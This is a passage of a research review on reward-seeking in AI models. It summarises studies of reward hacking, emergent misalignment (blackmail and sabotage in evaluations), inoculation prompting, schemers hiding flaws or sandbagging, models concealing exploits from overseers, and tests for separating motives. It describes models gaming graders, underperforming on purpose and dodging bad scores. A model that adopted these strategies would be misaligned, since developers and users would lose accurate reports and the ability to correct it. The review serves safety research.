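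The best experimental support comes from Apollo Research, which found that gpt-oss-120b followed its grader much more closely after learning to tamper with its tests. Training on outcomes could also have contributed to this change.

### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) whether cheating on code affects the rest of a model's behaviour. They taught a model about possible hacks, then trained it on exploitable coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises the result as strong and consistent misbehaviour on every evaluation, including sabotage, cooperation with malicious people and pretending to share the developers' aims. Researchers call this spread of misbehaviour from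 a narrow fault *emergent misalignment*.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect test cases, so an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had discovered cheating did it almost every time. They also averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, including scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that monitors its internal activity, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Average misbehaviour rose as the cheating began, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

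Most of this doesn't look like reward-seeking, because blackmail earns no reward from a coding grader. Jose and Stastny suggest that models have learned from their training text to associate reward hacking with bad character in general, so training that strengthens the first also strengthens the second. If so, a faulty reward can do serious damage without teaching a model to pursue reward itself.

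The effect isn't reliable. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce it in 2026 with Olmo 3 and gpt-oss models. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, their models cheated consistently but became misaligned only in some runs and on some tests. The type of model, the training tasks and the documents could all explain the difference from Anthropic's result.

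### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

*Inoculation prompting* is a simple remedy in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, then remove the instruction afterwards. In one prompt, Jose and Stastny told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models trained with such prompts cheated as much as the others, but their misbehaviour scores were very close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

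This might also reduce reward-seeking, partly because it brings the instructions into line with the grader. In the example with a 5% fault rate, the grader-pleaser's whole advantage came from the faulty episodes. If the user says that exploiting a faulty test is fine, an equally skilled model that follows the user's intent can exploit it too, so training no longer favors the grader-pleaser.

Removing the prompt doesn't always remove the cheating:

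- *Countdown-Code* (2026) used a mild prompt, "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly." Two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time in training and almost never once the researchers removed it.
- *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found cheating rates of 23% to 45% after inoculation, depending on the test prompt, with large differences between runs. Without any countermeasure, the rate reached 49.8% when the test prompt matched the training prompt.
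- *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* reports about 50% for the best general prompt and about 0% for one that described the exact cheat.

The specific prompt may work better because it makes the model cheat from the start, so the model has less to learn from training. But a developer who knows the exact cheat in advance could usually detect and penalise it directly.

Anders points out in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* that using the prompt takes some computation, and the prompt always gives the same advice. Training may therefore favour a model that ignores the prompt and cheats everywhere. A grader that never changes creates the same problem.

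A model can also behave well after inoculation only because the test looks different from training. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke examined seven inoculation setups and found that changing the prompt can make results look better or worse than they are. When they corrected for this in one setup, more of the wanted traits carried over to the test, but so did more of the unwanted traits that the prompt was supposed to confine to training.

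In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models with inoculation prompts. The models gave good answers to standard questions but misbehaved when the system prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it meant the opposite. Diluting bad examples with good ones hid the problem in a similar way. When 20% of its training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when it had to write its answers inside a code template.

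These experiments trained models to imitate fixed examples, without reinforcement learning. The problem was smaller but didn't disappear when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, both of which make the training more like reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in their own reinforcement-learning runs. One of them agreed that low rates of misbehaviour and wide error bars made those results hard to interpret.

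None of these studies measured whether a model's behavior changes with its beliefs about the grader, so the effect of inoculation on reward-seeking is only inferred. Inoculation could even be harmful, because a prompt about passing tests by any means draws the model's attention to the grader.

### What the model brings to training

Geodesic used a toy model to examine how much the starting point matters. In its main example, a policy can fail, work honestly or cheat. Failing earns 0, honest work earns 0.8 on average because some tasks are too hard, and cheating always earns 1. Each strategy has one adjustable weight, which changes in proportion to

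p × (R − average reward),

where p is how often the policy uses the strategy and R is what the strategy earns.

Suppose the policy starts out failing 94% of the time, working honestly 5% and cheating 1%, and that failure earns a reward of 0, honest work 0.8 and cheating 1. The average reward is then 0.05. The weight for each behavior grows in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That product is 0.05 × 0.75, or 0.0375, for honest work and 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.0095, for cheating. The weight for honest work therefore grows about four times as fast, although honest work earns less.

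The advantage doesn't last. Once the policy works honestly 99% of the time and cheats 1%, the average reward is 0.802. Honest work now earns slightly less than that, so its weight falls while the weight for cheating rises. Cheating then takes about 270 more units of time to reach half of all attempts, or about 2,530 if its share starts at 0.1% instead of 1%. In this toy model, a good start delays cheating, but continued training always leads to it eventually.

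In practice, training uses a limited number of attempts, so luck also affects what a model learns. Geodesic simulated policies that would have learned honest work if every update had followed the exact average over all possible attempts. Some of them happened to try cheating early and learned to cheat instead.

A good start protects for longer when two strategies earn the same reward. Geodesic added motives to the model, including an aligned one and a misaligned one that succeed equally often in training but behave differently elsewhere. Whichever was more common at the start grew to dominate. Success rates during training were the same whichever motive won, so a developer couldn't use them to tell which one had. Geodesic stresses that these results don't prove anything about language models, and the simulations cover only one task. More varied tasks may help reasoning about reward overcome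 a low starting share, as *Physics of RL* predicts.

Models differ in how readily they learn to cheat. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. It suspects that Qwen 3 models, unlike the gpt-oss models, tend not to apply exploits learned on one problem to others.

A model's first attempts can also trap it in a poor strategy. In a boat-racing game, the models that Çağatan and Zhao trained stepped back and forth over one tile for about 22 points, although completing laps would have earned around 50. They settled on this hack before they had ever tried a lap. A competent reward-seeker would have avoided it, since laps scored higher. In the shortcut game, which had a similar problem, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut.

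### What the model has read

Jose and Stastny tested whether training on documents could replace inoculation prompts. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. This seemed to instil that view, since the model described reward hacking favourably, defended the view in debate and approved of its own cheating.

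After the model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had read nothing. It scored 0.37 to 0.55 across runs on the combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. It also started cheating sooner.

A different set of documents, which linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, had the intended effect. Llama hadn't previously associated the two. After reinforcement learning, the models that had been given these documents and had learned to cheat judged actions by their consequences much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that invented documents can create a new association but don't easily break an old one, at least at this scale. They tested only one model and one set of tasks.

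The planted-belief experiments on o3 used documents that gave the grader arbitrary preferences, such as double quotation marks. A model has few existing beliefs about such preferences that could conflict with the planted ones. But a model that has read a lot about AIs gaming their scores may be hard to correct with a few thousand reassuring documents, and asking it what it now believes wouldn't show that the correction had failed.

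### Choosing which motives get practice

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that a model in training explores different motives as well as different actions. Developers who want better performance already have good reason to guide which actions it explores, but much less reason to guide which motives it explores.

Rewards provide little information about a model's motives, which the post presents as an opportunity. If an honest motive and a grader-pleasing motive lead to the same successful action, developers can encourage the honest one without reducing the reward, so training shouldn't undo their work. They could do this by using prompts, discarding attempts with suspicious reasoning, or letting the model report tasks with faulty graders. The account agent, for instance, might practise explaining each call in terms of what the customer needs.

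The argument is weaker when the grader is wrong, because the two motives then lead to different actions and pleasing the grader scores better. Training may also change only what the model writes. An agent could learn to talk about customers' needs while something else determines its choices, much as people invent respectable reasons for what they do.

The post calls its evidence suggestive. For example, training on correct answers can increase later hacking if the reasoning behind those answers dwells on exploits, so the reasoning matters as well as the results. But no experiment the post cites cleanly separates the effect of motives from the effect of actions.

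### Rewarding good conduct directly

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded a model for the behaviour they wanted. They used invented conversations, in settings from medicine to engineering, that each called for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or openness to correction. Each conversation came with criteria for scoring the answer. These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning, and ordinary tasks made up the rest. A comparison model was trained on ordinary tasks alone, with the same amount of computing power.

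The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on three.

Another version received trait training only on health conversations, but it still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming tasks designed to tempt a model into cheating, its score for avoiding hacks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Good behaviour can evidently spread from one narrow area to others, as bad behaviour does in emergent misalignment.

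The gain depended on what was rewarded. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly. More frequent refusals explain only part of the gain. The model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%, but it also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

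None of this shows that trait training reduces reward-seeking. A model could learn that graders favor honesty and become honest for that reason, as the late o3 checkpoint did. Such a model would probably also do well on honesty evaluations, because it would expect their graders to favor honesty too.

Jagadeesh and colleagues partly addressed this by testing on data from real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. The model with trait training did better on 14 of 16 such evaluations, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. A model might still imagine a grader in ordinary use. Testing the trained model under opposing beliefs about its grader would be more informative than another set of benchmarks.

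### Giving reward-seeking a harmless outlet

In a proposal from Redwood Research, Anders assumes that faulty rewards may produce a bad motive whatever developers do, and argues that developers should therefore choose the least dangerous one in advance. Anders calls it a *spillway motivation*, after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. The model would want a high score on its current task and nothing beyond that task. If training rewarded cheating, the updates would then strengthen this limited desire rather than something worse, such as a desire for power.

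After training, developers would satisfy the desire by telling the model it will get the maximum score whatever it does. The model should then have no reason to cheat, and its other motives can guide it. In the account agent's case, the company would promise the maximum score for every account, and the agent could tell a customer that a rival's product is better without losing anything it wants.

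*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* reports a first test with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained the model on documents about a fictional AI with this motivation, then on 200 examples of it cheating because its desire for a high score was unsatisfied. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on 93 problems, each with a faulty test case. When promised full marks on new problems, the model cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 100% when it was trained without the 200 examples.

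The 10% compares well with the 50% for general inoculation prompts, but the comparison is unfair because the inoculated models had no preparation before reinforcement learning. The examples also used the same kind of cheat that the model later encountered in training, and developers often won't know in advance which kind that will be.

It isn't clear that the model learned the intended desire, either. Without a promise of full marks, it cheated even on easy problems with correct tests, where an honest answer would have earned the same score and pleased the user. It may have learned only to cheat whenever the prompt said that its desire was unsatisfied.

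The proposal depends on the disputed claim that training strengthens a desire for reward. Promising a model full marks can stop cheating that comes from wanting a high score, but not cheating that is merely a habit, as Anders acknowledges. If Turner is right that training mostly builds habits and task goals, satisfying a desire for reward will often do nothing. The desire for a high score might also crowd out the good motives that should take over after training, which Anders considers an important uncertainty.

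### Charging for long reasoning

A penalty on long answers can make reasoning about the grader lower a model's average reward, as an earlier calculation showed, but the model may be able to reduce that penalty. Suppose a full analysis of the grader incurs a penalty of 0.05 per episode and raises the success rate by 60 percentage points in the 5% of episodes with a faulty grader. The average gain is 0.03, which is less than the penalty, so a model that always does the analysis earns less reward overall.

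The model might instead learn a quick way to check when the full analysis is worthwhile, at a penalty of 0.005. The total penalty would then average 0.0075, well below the gain. A penalty on length may therefore teach a model to think about its grader briefly and selectively. It could also move the reasoning from the written text, which developers can read, to internal activity, which they need special tools to find. The case for such penalties is only theoretical, and they also discourage careful thought about what the user wants.

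| Detail of training | Likely effect on reward-seeking | Type of support |
|---|---|---|
| Sparser or later rewards | Unclear | Arguments and models pointing both ways; apparently no direct experiment |
| A score for every step, with ordinary training | Unclear | Argument; experiments show only that hacking continues |
| Credit for each step alone, plus approval | Removes the gain from multi-step cheats but leaves a reason to please the overseer | Experiments on hacking; a proof about incentives |
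| Graders that vary and that the model can read about | Increase | Argument; small experiments |
| A grader that often disagrees with the instructions | Increase | Experiment that measured reward-seeking, without a secure grader for comparison |
| Permission to cheat during training | Possibly a decrease | Argument; experiments on hacking and misbehaviour, with mixed results |
| Reasoning about reward already common at the start | Increase | Toy models |
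| Documents about reward hacking | Depends on what the model already associates with it | Experiment on other traits |
| Encouraging good motives during training | Decrease, if it changes more than the wording | Argument |
| Rewards for beneficial traits | Unclear | Large experiment on conduct |
| A spillway motivation | Increase in training, with little effect in use if the promise of full marks works | Argument; small early experiment on hacking |
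| Penalties on long reasoning | Less long reasoning about graders, but perhaps more quick checks | Argument |
| More varied tasks | Increase | Toy model |

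## Would a reward-seeking model want reward for its own sake?

A model may follow its grader closely because it wants a high score for its own sake or because it wants the score as a means to something else, and the planted-belief results fit both explanations. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* accepts this but suggests that current models probably try to please the grader without an ulterior motive. We can't settle the question by reading what models write, because a model may write about what its grader rewards without saying why it wants to please the grader.

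Suppose the account agent believes that its company scores it on renewals, and acts on that belief. At least five motives would produce this behaviour in training:

- **Reward as an end:** The agent wants the 1 itself.
- **Approval as an end:** It wants the people overseeing it to think well of its work, and values the score as a sign that they do.
- **Being kept or deployed:** It wants to be the model that the company uses, and high scores help it get chosen.
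- **Protecting another goal:** It cares about something else, and earns high scores so that training leaves that goal alone.
- **A habit of checking:** It looks for whatever counts towards the score and acts on it, because training strengthened this routine. It has no further aim.

The habit is easy to overlook, but it meets the definition of reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues use, because the agent's behaviour would change with its beliefs about the grader.

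Wanting reward for its own sake can also mean several things. Carlsmith distinguishes a model that wants the reward it will actually receive from one that wants to do whatever would score well if somebody checked. If the company used only one account in ten for training, the first might try to get its account into that tenth, but the second would have no reason to. A model could also want high marks from whichever grader is in use, or only from the one it first trained under. If the company replaced the renewal count with a customer survey, a model that cared only about its original grader would keep pressing for renewals, though further training would weaken that goal.

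### Goals close to reward

In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Alex Mallen argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also take several related kinds of model seriously. Reward is a single goal that a model can pursue on every task, and pursuing it for its own sake takes no extra reasoning about some distant purpose. But the same is true of other goals closely tied to whether training or developers select a model's way of acting. Mallen calls models with any of these goals *fitness-seekers*, and describes three main types:

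- A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high reward for the current episode.
- A *return-on-the-action seeker* wants only the credit that its current action will get.
- A *deployment influence-seeker* wants to be the one doing the work after training, even if this means giving up reward.

If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and there is no discounting, every action gets the same credit. The first two types then behave identically, so training can't favor one over the other. They can differ when different actions get credit for different things, as under MONA. Mallen thinks a model that cares only about its current action might be safer, because it would be nearly impossible to seize power with one action.

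Details of the training algorithm can also separate reward from influence. PPO limits how much one update can change an action's probability, usually to about 20%, so a very large reward may strengthen an action no more than a moderate one does. Suppose any reward above 2 has the same effect as a reward of 2. A safe plan always earns 1, and a gamble has a 15% chance of earning 10. The gamble has the higher average reward, 1.5 against 1, but its average effect on training is that of a reward of only 0.3. A model that wanted reward would gamble, but training would favour a model that chose the safe plan. The account agent's rewards are all 0 or 1, so both kinds of model would choose the plan most likely to succeed.

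The honest tests described earlier, which credibly offer a high reward for harmful behaviour, catch reward-seekers but not influence-seekers. An influence-seeker has the same reason to refuse as a schemer does if accepting would get it retired. Developers who remove every model that accepts may therefore end up with influence-seekers.

Mallen's argument is a good reason not to assume that reward is the only general goal training might produce. But it also makes the prediction less specific, because we can't use considerations that support several goals equally to predict which one a model will have. Mallen also acknowledges a problem specific to influence-seeking. During ordinary training, a model gains influence only through reward, so a willingness to gain it in other ways might fade from disuse. Tests before release add some separate pressure to keep that willingness, since a model has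 to pass them to be deployed.

### Reward now or power later

Carlsmith compares reward-on-the-episode seekers with schemers, which earn reward to gain power later for themselves or other AIs. In 2023, he estimated a 25% chance that standard training on varied, long, real-world tasks would produce a model that performed well in substantial part to gain such power. The estimate assumed that the model would be somewhat more capable than people, pursue goals coherently, and understand its own situation.

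An account agent and a schemer differ most in how far ahead they have reason to plan. Suppose no AI will be able to seize control of its reward process for at least six months. An account agent that cares only about its 90-day episode has no reason to help prepare for this, and would report another AI's preparations if reporting earned reward. A schemer might start preparing immediately. If the episode lasted a year, both could have a reason to prepare.

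Suppose the account agent also gets a chance on day 10 to hide a flaw in the billing software that would later let it record renewals at will. Hiding the flaw would slightly lower the current customer's chance of renewing, and the agent doesn't expect to get caught.

| What the agent wants | Flaw becomes usable on day 40 | Flaw becomes usable on day 150 | Flaw becomes usable in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
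| Reward for this account | Hides it | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Reward for all its copies over the next year | Hides it | Hides it | Leaves it alone |
| Power for a long-term goal | Hides it | Hides it | Hides it |

Schemers may also hide what they can do. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers ask a model to hack into a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. Success is easy to check, so a reward-seeker does its best. A schemer might deliberately fail so that the developers underestimate it. But failing earns less reward, so training discourages it, and Carlsmith thinks the risk of discovery might keep a schemer from trying. A schemer this cautious would behave much like a reward-seeker for as long as people could still stop it.

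This comparison depends on where an episode actually ends, which may not be where the developers think. Carlsmith describes a test in which an agent can take 1 point each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Simple policy-gradient agents learn to take the point, which suggests training gives them no reason to care about the next day. But Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action will lead to, sometimes produced agents that gave the points to the next day's agent almost 90% of the time. Developers can also extend an episode by editing its reward later, because the model may learn to care about what happens to the record.

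A model that wants reward for its own sake can care about reward beyond a single episode. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* (2026), Anders describes models that want reward for every copy with the same weights. Suppose developers ask a model, in a separate episode, to report any cheating in its earlier work, and reward it for honesty. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode would confess, but one that wants reward for all its copies might stay silent so that the developers don't fix the exploit and the copies can keep using it.

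The post describes such models as essentially schemers, although reward is their final goal. For near-future reward-seekers, it gives a 55% chance that they will care only about the current episode and a 45% chance that they will also care about what happens beyond it. These judgements depend on a model's concept of itself. Training text often refers to an AI by its model name, which encourages a broad self-concept, but according to the post, that concept would probably be easy to change. If so, a slight change in it could make a model much more dangerous without changing its final goal.

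### How a means can become an end

Suppose the account agent starts out with some other goal. On every account, it reasons that a high score will protect that goal, so it should find out what the grader checks. The first part of this reasoning always leads to the same conclusion, so a model that skips it and goes straight to what the grader checks takes the same actions with less reasoning. If training penalises long reasoning, skipping it also earns a slightly higher score.

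Mallen suggests that a schemer might in this way "forget" why it wanted to be selected and become an influence-seeker. But it might not, because training would directly remove the original goal only if keeping it lowered the score or took up capacity the model could use to raise it. Otherwise, the goal would fade only if other updates happened to disturb it.

The maze agent that kept collecting keys it didn't need is a simple example of a policy that pursues a means more than is useful. The agent probably never deliberately pursued keys in order to open chests. Training may simply have strengthened key-collecting from the start, so what looks like a final goal needn't have begun as part of a plan.

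A model that starts out wanting reward for its own sake can also end up with other goals. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) considers what such a model would do in ordinary use, where there may be no reward. It might act as though it were still in training, fall back on its other motives, or reflect on what it wants, with unpredictable results. Long-term goals are more likely to spread, because a model that has one has a reason to pass it on to other copies, for example through shared notes. A model that wants a high score on its current task has much less reason to do this. A test before release could therefore correctly identify reward as a model's final goal and still be a poor guide to its behaviour months later.

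### Reward functions that pay for the means

Developers can also mistake a means for an end when they design a reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how serious even a small mistake of this kind can be. Their example has three states, which could stand for stages in the account agent's work:

- In the *common state*, such as a quiet period, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
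- In the *instrumental state*, such as a negotiation, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- In the *terminal state*, such as a renewal, the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the quiet period, one in negotiation and one at renewal. It earns (−1 + 100)/102, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that negotiates forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

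Now suppose the developers mistakenly set the reward for negotiating at 5 because negotiating usually leads to a renewal. Negotiating forever earns 5 per step, while moving on earns (5 + 100)/102, or about 1.03, per step. Negotiating forever is therefore the best policy under the developers' reward, even though it is the worst under the true reward.

Marklund and colleagues define this kind of mistake precisely. Let r be the true reward. The value V* of a state is the total future reward the best policy can expect from there, after subtracting that policy's long-run average at each step. A proxy reward r̂ *conflates* reward and value if, apart from its scale and zero point,

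r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*,

for some β above 0 and up to 1. If we set the value of the quiet period to zero, the value of negotiation is about 97 in this example, because a renewal is one step away. A β of 0.03 then gives negotiation a proxy reward of about 1.9, while moving on still earns only about 1.0 per step. Negotiating forever becomes the best policy once β exceeds about 0.02. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, has this effect if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

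Such mistakes can easily come from human feedback. Someone comparing two excerpts of the agent's work may prefer the one that ends in a promising negotiation, because a renewal looks close. A common method for learning rewards from such comparisons assumes that people judge only what has already happened. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in a simple model with unlimited comparisons of single steps, this method learns V* instead of r. They also cite an agent trained on *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward of this kind, which climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

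These theorems are about which policy maximises a flawed reward function. They assume the agent finds that policy, so they don't show that policy-gradient training would find it, or what the resulting model would want. An agent stuck in negotiation might want the proxy reward, want to negotiate, or just negotiate out of habit. The means and ends in the example also belong to the people who define the reward, not to the model, so the result doesn't show that a model which seeks reward as a means will come to want it as an end. But it suggests that even a slight attachment to a means could matter a lot in a capable planner, if the means is always available and the real goal can't easily be reached often.

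A pure outcome reward avoids this mistake because it rewards only the renewal. The risk arises when developers add rewards for intermediate results to speed up learning. They can reduce it by rewarding changes in the expected outcome, as RUDDER does, because an agent that just stays in negotiation then gets no extra reward.

### Offers that would separate the motives

In training, a high score usually comes with approval, an update to the model's weights and a better chance of deployment. To find out which of these a model wants, researchers could offer them separately. Suppose the account agent repeatedly chooses between two equally good email templates, and the company attaches one of these outcomes to one template. If the agent doesn't care about that outcome, it should choose each template about half the time. With 100 choices, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so choosing one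 template 60% of the time would be some evidence of a preference.

| Motive | A score of 1 that nobody sees and no update uses | No score, but training stops and the company releases the model as it is | Release, but only after training replaces its other goals | A sincere compliment, with no score or update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | Wants it | Doesn't care | Doesn't care | Doesn't care |
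| Approval | Doesn't care | Doesn't care | Doesn't care | Wants it |
| Being kept or deployed | Doesn't care | Wants it | Wants it, if it regards the retrained model as itself | Doesn't care |
| Protecting another goal | Doesn't care | Wants it | Avoids it | Doesn't care |
| Habit of checking | Chooses it if the offer looks like a familiar scoring rule | Doesn't care | Doesn't care | Doesn't care |

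The agent might open the grading file because it wants reward or only out of habit, and the unseen score doesn't show which. The company could test this by deducting points whenever the agent opens the file. An agent that wants reward should stop once it understands the rule, but one with only the habit would probably continue until further training changed it.

A model might also want reinforcement itself. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that wants its developers to calculate an update with a reward of 1 but doesn't care whether anyone uses the updated weights. The developers could satisfy it by applying the update to a copy and then deleting that copy, although an influence-seeking model would gain nothing from this.

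Mallen, who wrote the essay, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a version of such a choice. In one of two attempts, the model reluctantly chose a $50 charity donation, with another $5 for completing the task. In the other, it refused to choose. A summary of its reasoning included "I'm not a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up". This may be true, or the model may have thought its developers would disapprove of such a preference, and two attempts aren't enough to tell which.

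*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* proposes testing whether a model's behaviour depends on its graders having power over its long-term goal. Researchers could do this without explicit offers by planting beliefs about what graders can do. One pair of copies could be taught that scores decide which models stay in use, and another pair that scores have no further effect. Suppose the grader gap, which measures how far a model favours its grader over a rival party, is 60 points in the first pair. If it is 55 in the second, the model's interest in its grader hardly depends on the grader's power. If it is 5, most of that interest is probably instrumental.

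Even then, a 55-point gap could come from habit, and a drop to 5 could mean that the model no longer regards a powerless grader as a grader. The model may also form a different belief from the one intended. When the same researchers tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that a high benchmark score would lead developers to remove some of its abilities, the model sometimes concluded that they had already done so. It then did badly on purpose because it thought it was no longer smart enough to do well.

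### Why a suspicious model spoils the tests

Carlsmith contrasts honest tests with traps, which are meant to trick a model into revealing itself. But an honest test works only if the model believes the offer. Suppose ordinary work earns the account agent a reward 30% of the time, and the company offers it a guaranteed reward for lying to a customer. If the agent expects no reward when the offer is a trap, it should accept only if it thinks the offer is more than 30% likely to be real. If it thinks the likelihood is 20%, an agent that wants only reward will refuse, as would a schemer or an honest model.

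Suspicion can also lead models with different motives to choose the same answer. Suppose a model thinks that a researcher is watching the template test and will decide what happens to the model. If it wants reward, it may expect a hidden score for the answer the researcher prefers. A model that wants approval will try to give that answer anyway, and one that wants to be deployed or to protect another goal also has a reason to give it. The choices then show what the model thinks the researcher wants, and the differences in the table disappear.

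Acting on the results can make later tests less reliable. If developers train against a model's choice in an honest test, the model may learn not to believe later offers. Mallen recommends that developers keep their promises even in small experiments, and he donated the $55 from the Claude trial.

A test that looks like ordinary work might arouse less suspicion. For example, developers could ask the account agent to review another copy's accounts and reward it for finding misconduct. According to Mallen's analysis of fitness-seeking, a model that cares only about reward on its own episode has no clear reason to protect the other copy. An influence-seeker might stay silent, because a report could lead the company to withdraw both. The test works only if people can recognise the misconduct once it is reported. Otherwise, reporting it may earn no reward, and even a model that seeks only reward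 would have no reason to do so.

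## What changes when the reward is a real-world result weeks later?

Most models in the reward-seeking experiments trained on tasks that a program can grade within minutes, but the account agent has to wait until day 90 for a customer's decision. The delay affects what the agent can find out about its reward, how fast training can act on that reward, and what companies choose to reward.

### One training cycle

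On the first day, the company gives a batch of accounts to the current version of the agent. Over the next 90 days, the agent can learn about its reward process only from what it can open, such as a page about renewal targets on the company's internal site, a sales dashboard or the layout of the customer database. It can also influence the result throughout this period.

Then the customer signs or leaves, and the agent plays no part in what follows. The billing system records the outcome by its own rules, so it may count a customer who signs on day 93 as lost. A training script matches each record to an episode and handles awkward cases, such as an account that a salesperson took over halfway through. The training algorithm updates the policy, and the company gives the new version the next batch. The agent sees none of these steps unless it has access to the script or its logs.

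However, later versions can see some of the results. An agent that takes over an account from last quarter may find the renewal in the customer's file, next to the messages its predecessor sent. This gives it much the same information as seeing the reward would. If it can search the whole database, it could compare thousands of old accounts and work out what tends to come before a recorded renewal.

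The matching step can teach an agent something even if the agent never sees the script. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trains its coding model Composer partly on how real users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the bad score. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

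They describe the trick as deliberate, but a policy gradient can produce it even if the agent never reasons about scores. Suppose the account agent's training script drops every account that the agent hands to a salesperson. A customer in serious trouble has a 5% chance of renewing, and the baseline is 20%. Any other action the agent takes on such an account gets an average advantage of −0.15, while handing it over gets no update. Training makes those other actions less likely, so handing over becomes more likely even though it has never earned a reward.

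### Why slow results may discourage reward-seeking

A coding agent can often run the tests that will grade it, but the account agent can only try to predict the customer's decision. To do that, it needs to understand customers more than graders. Noise in the result also makes any helpful strategy spread more slowly, including one that involves thinking about the record.

Slow results also mean fewer updates. If each update could raise the odds of a strategy by at most 20%, a strategy used in 1% of episodes would need 26 updates to reach half of them. At four updates a year, that would take six and a half years. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, so 26 updates would take it less than six days.

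But infrequent updates also make it harder to remove an existing habit. If the agent already thinks about graders because of earlier training on coding tasks, four updates a year will do little to change that. A slow reward therefore protects the company mainly against reward-seeking that would develop on the job.

The measured result may also be close to what the company wants. A billing record is wrong much less often than a typical set of software tests, because somebody is paying the bill. In the earlier example, where the grader was faulty in 1% of episodes, it took about 36,000 episodes of each strategy to detect the advantage of pleasing the grader. A company with 300 accounts a quarter would need 60 years to collect enough episodes for both strategies. But this protects only against a model learning to exploit false records of renewal, and not against the much larger problem that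 customers can renew without having received good service.

### Why they may encourage it

The customer's decision has many causes, and the agent can influence most of them over 90 days. It can affect what the customer believes about rival products, how hard it is to export data, when the contract comes up for renewal and which accounts stay in the batch. Apollo Research argues that long, difficult tasks often reward undesirable strategies such as accumulating resources, misrepresenting information and getting round rules. An agent aiming to get a 1 recorded in the database has a reason to consider all of these, whereas very few would be relevant to an agent aiming to meet the customer's needs.

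The record can also reflect the outcome less closely than the word "renewal" suggests. Intercom, a customer-service software company, charges for each conversation that its agent, Fin, resolves. According to a company reply in bosbeest's thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a conversation counts as resolved when the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help, so a customer who silently gives up would count too. *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a post on the same forum, points out that Intercom corrects the record if the customer reopens the conversation, but not if the customer sends an email three days later. Intercom may well use a stricter rule for training than for billing, but an agent trained on this record would get the same reward for discouraging a customer as for helping one.

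If a single metric, such as recorded renewals, covers every task, all the agent's experience is relevant to learning what raises that metric. But this favours aiming at the renewals themselves just as much as aiming at the record of them.

An account agent may also read its own targets in company documents. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests what agents do with such targets in 40 simulated work scenarios. Each scenario has one version that instructs the agent to reach a result and another that gives it only a performance target. In these tests, models under pressure from the target often did things they later judged unethical.

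*EAIR* (2026) comes closer to the account agent's work. In one of its tests, several agents dealt with a customer over a simulated quarter and could together pay up to $40 in compensation. They exceeded this cap in 48 of 60 episodes. In 47 of those, every payment was within the paying agent's own limit and only the total was too high. This happened in 21 of 30 episodes under mild pressure to meet targets and in 26 of 30 under strong pressure, a difference of only about 1.6 standard errors. Poor coordination therefore explains more of the overspending than the targets do. The extra spending also didn't help the agents meet their service targets, which they met equally rarely in both conditions.

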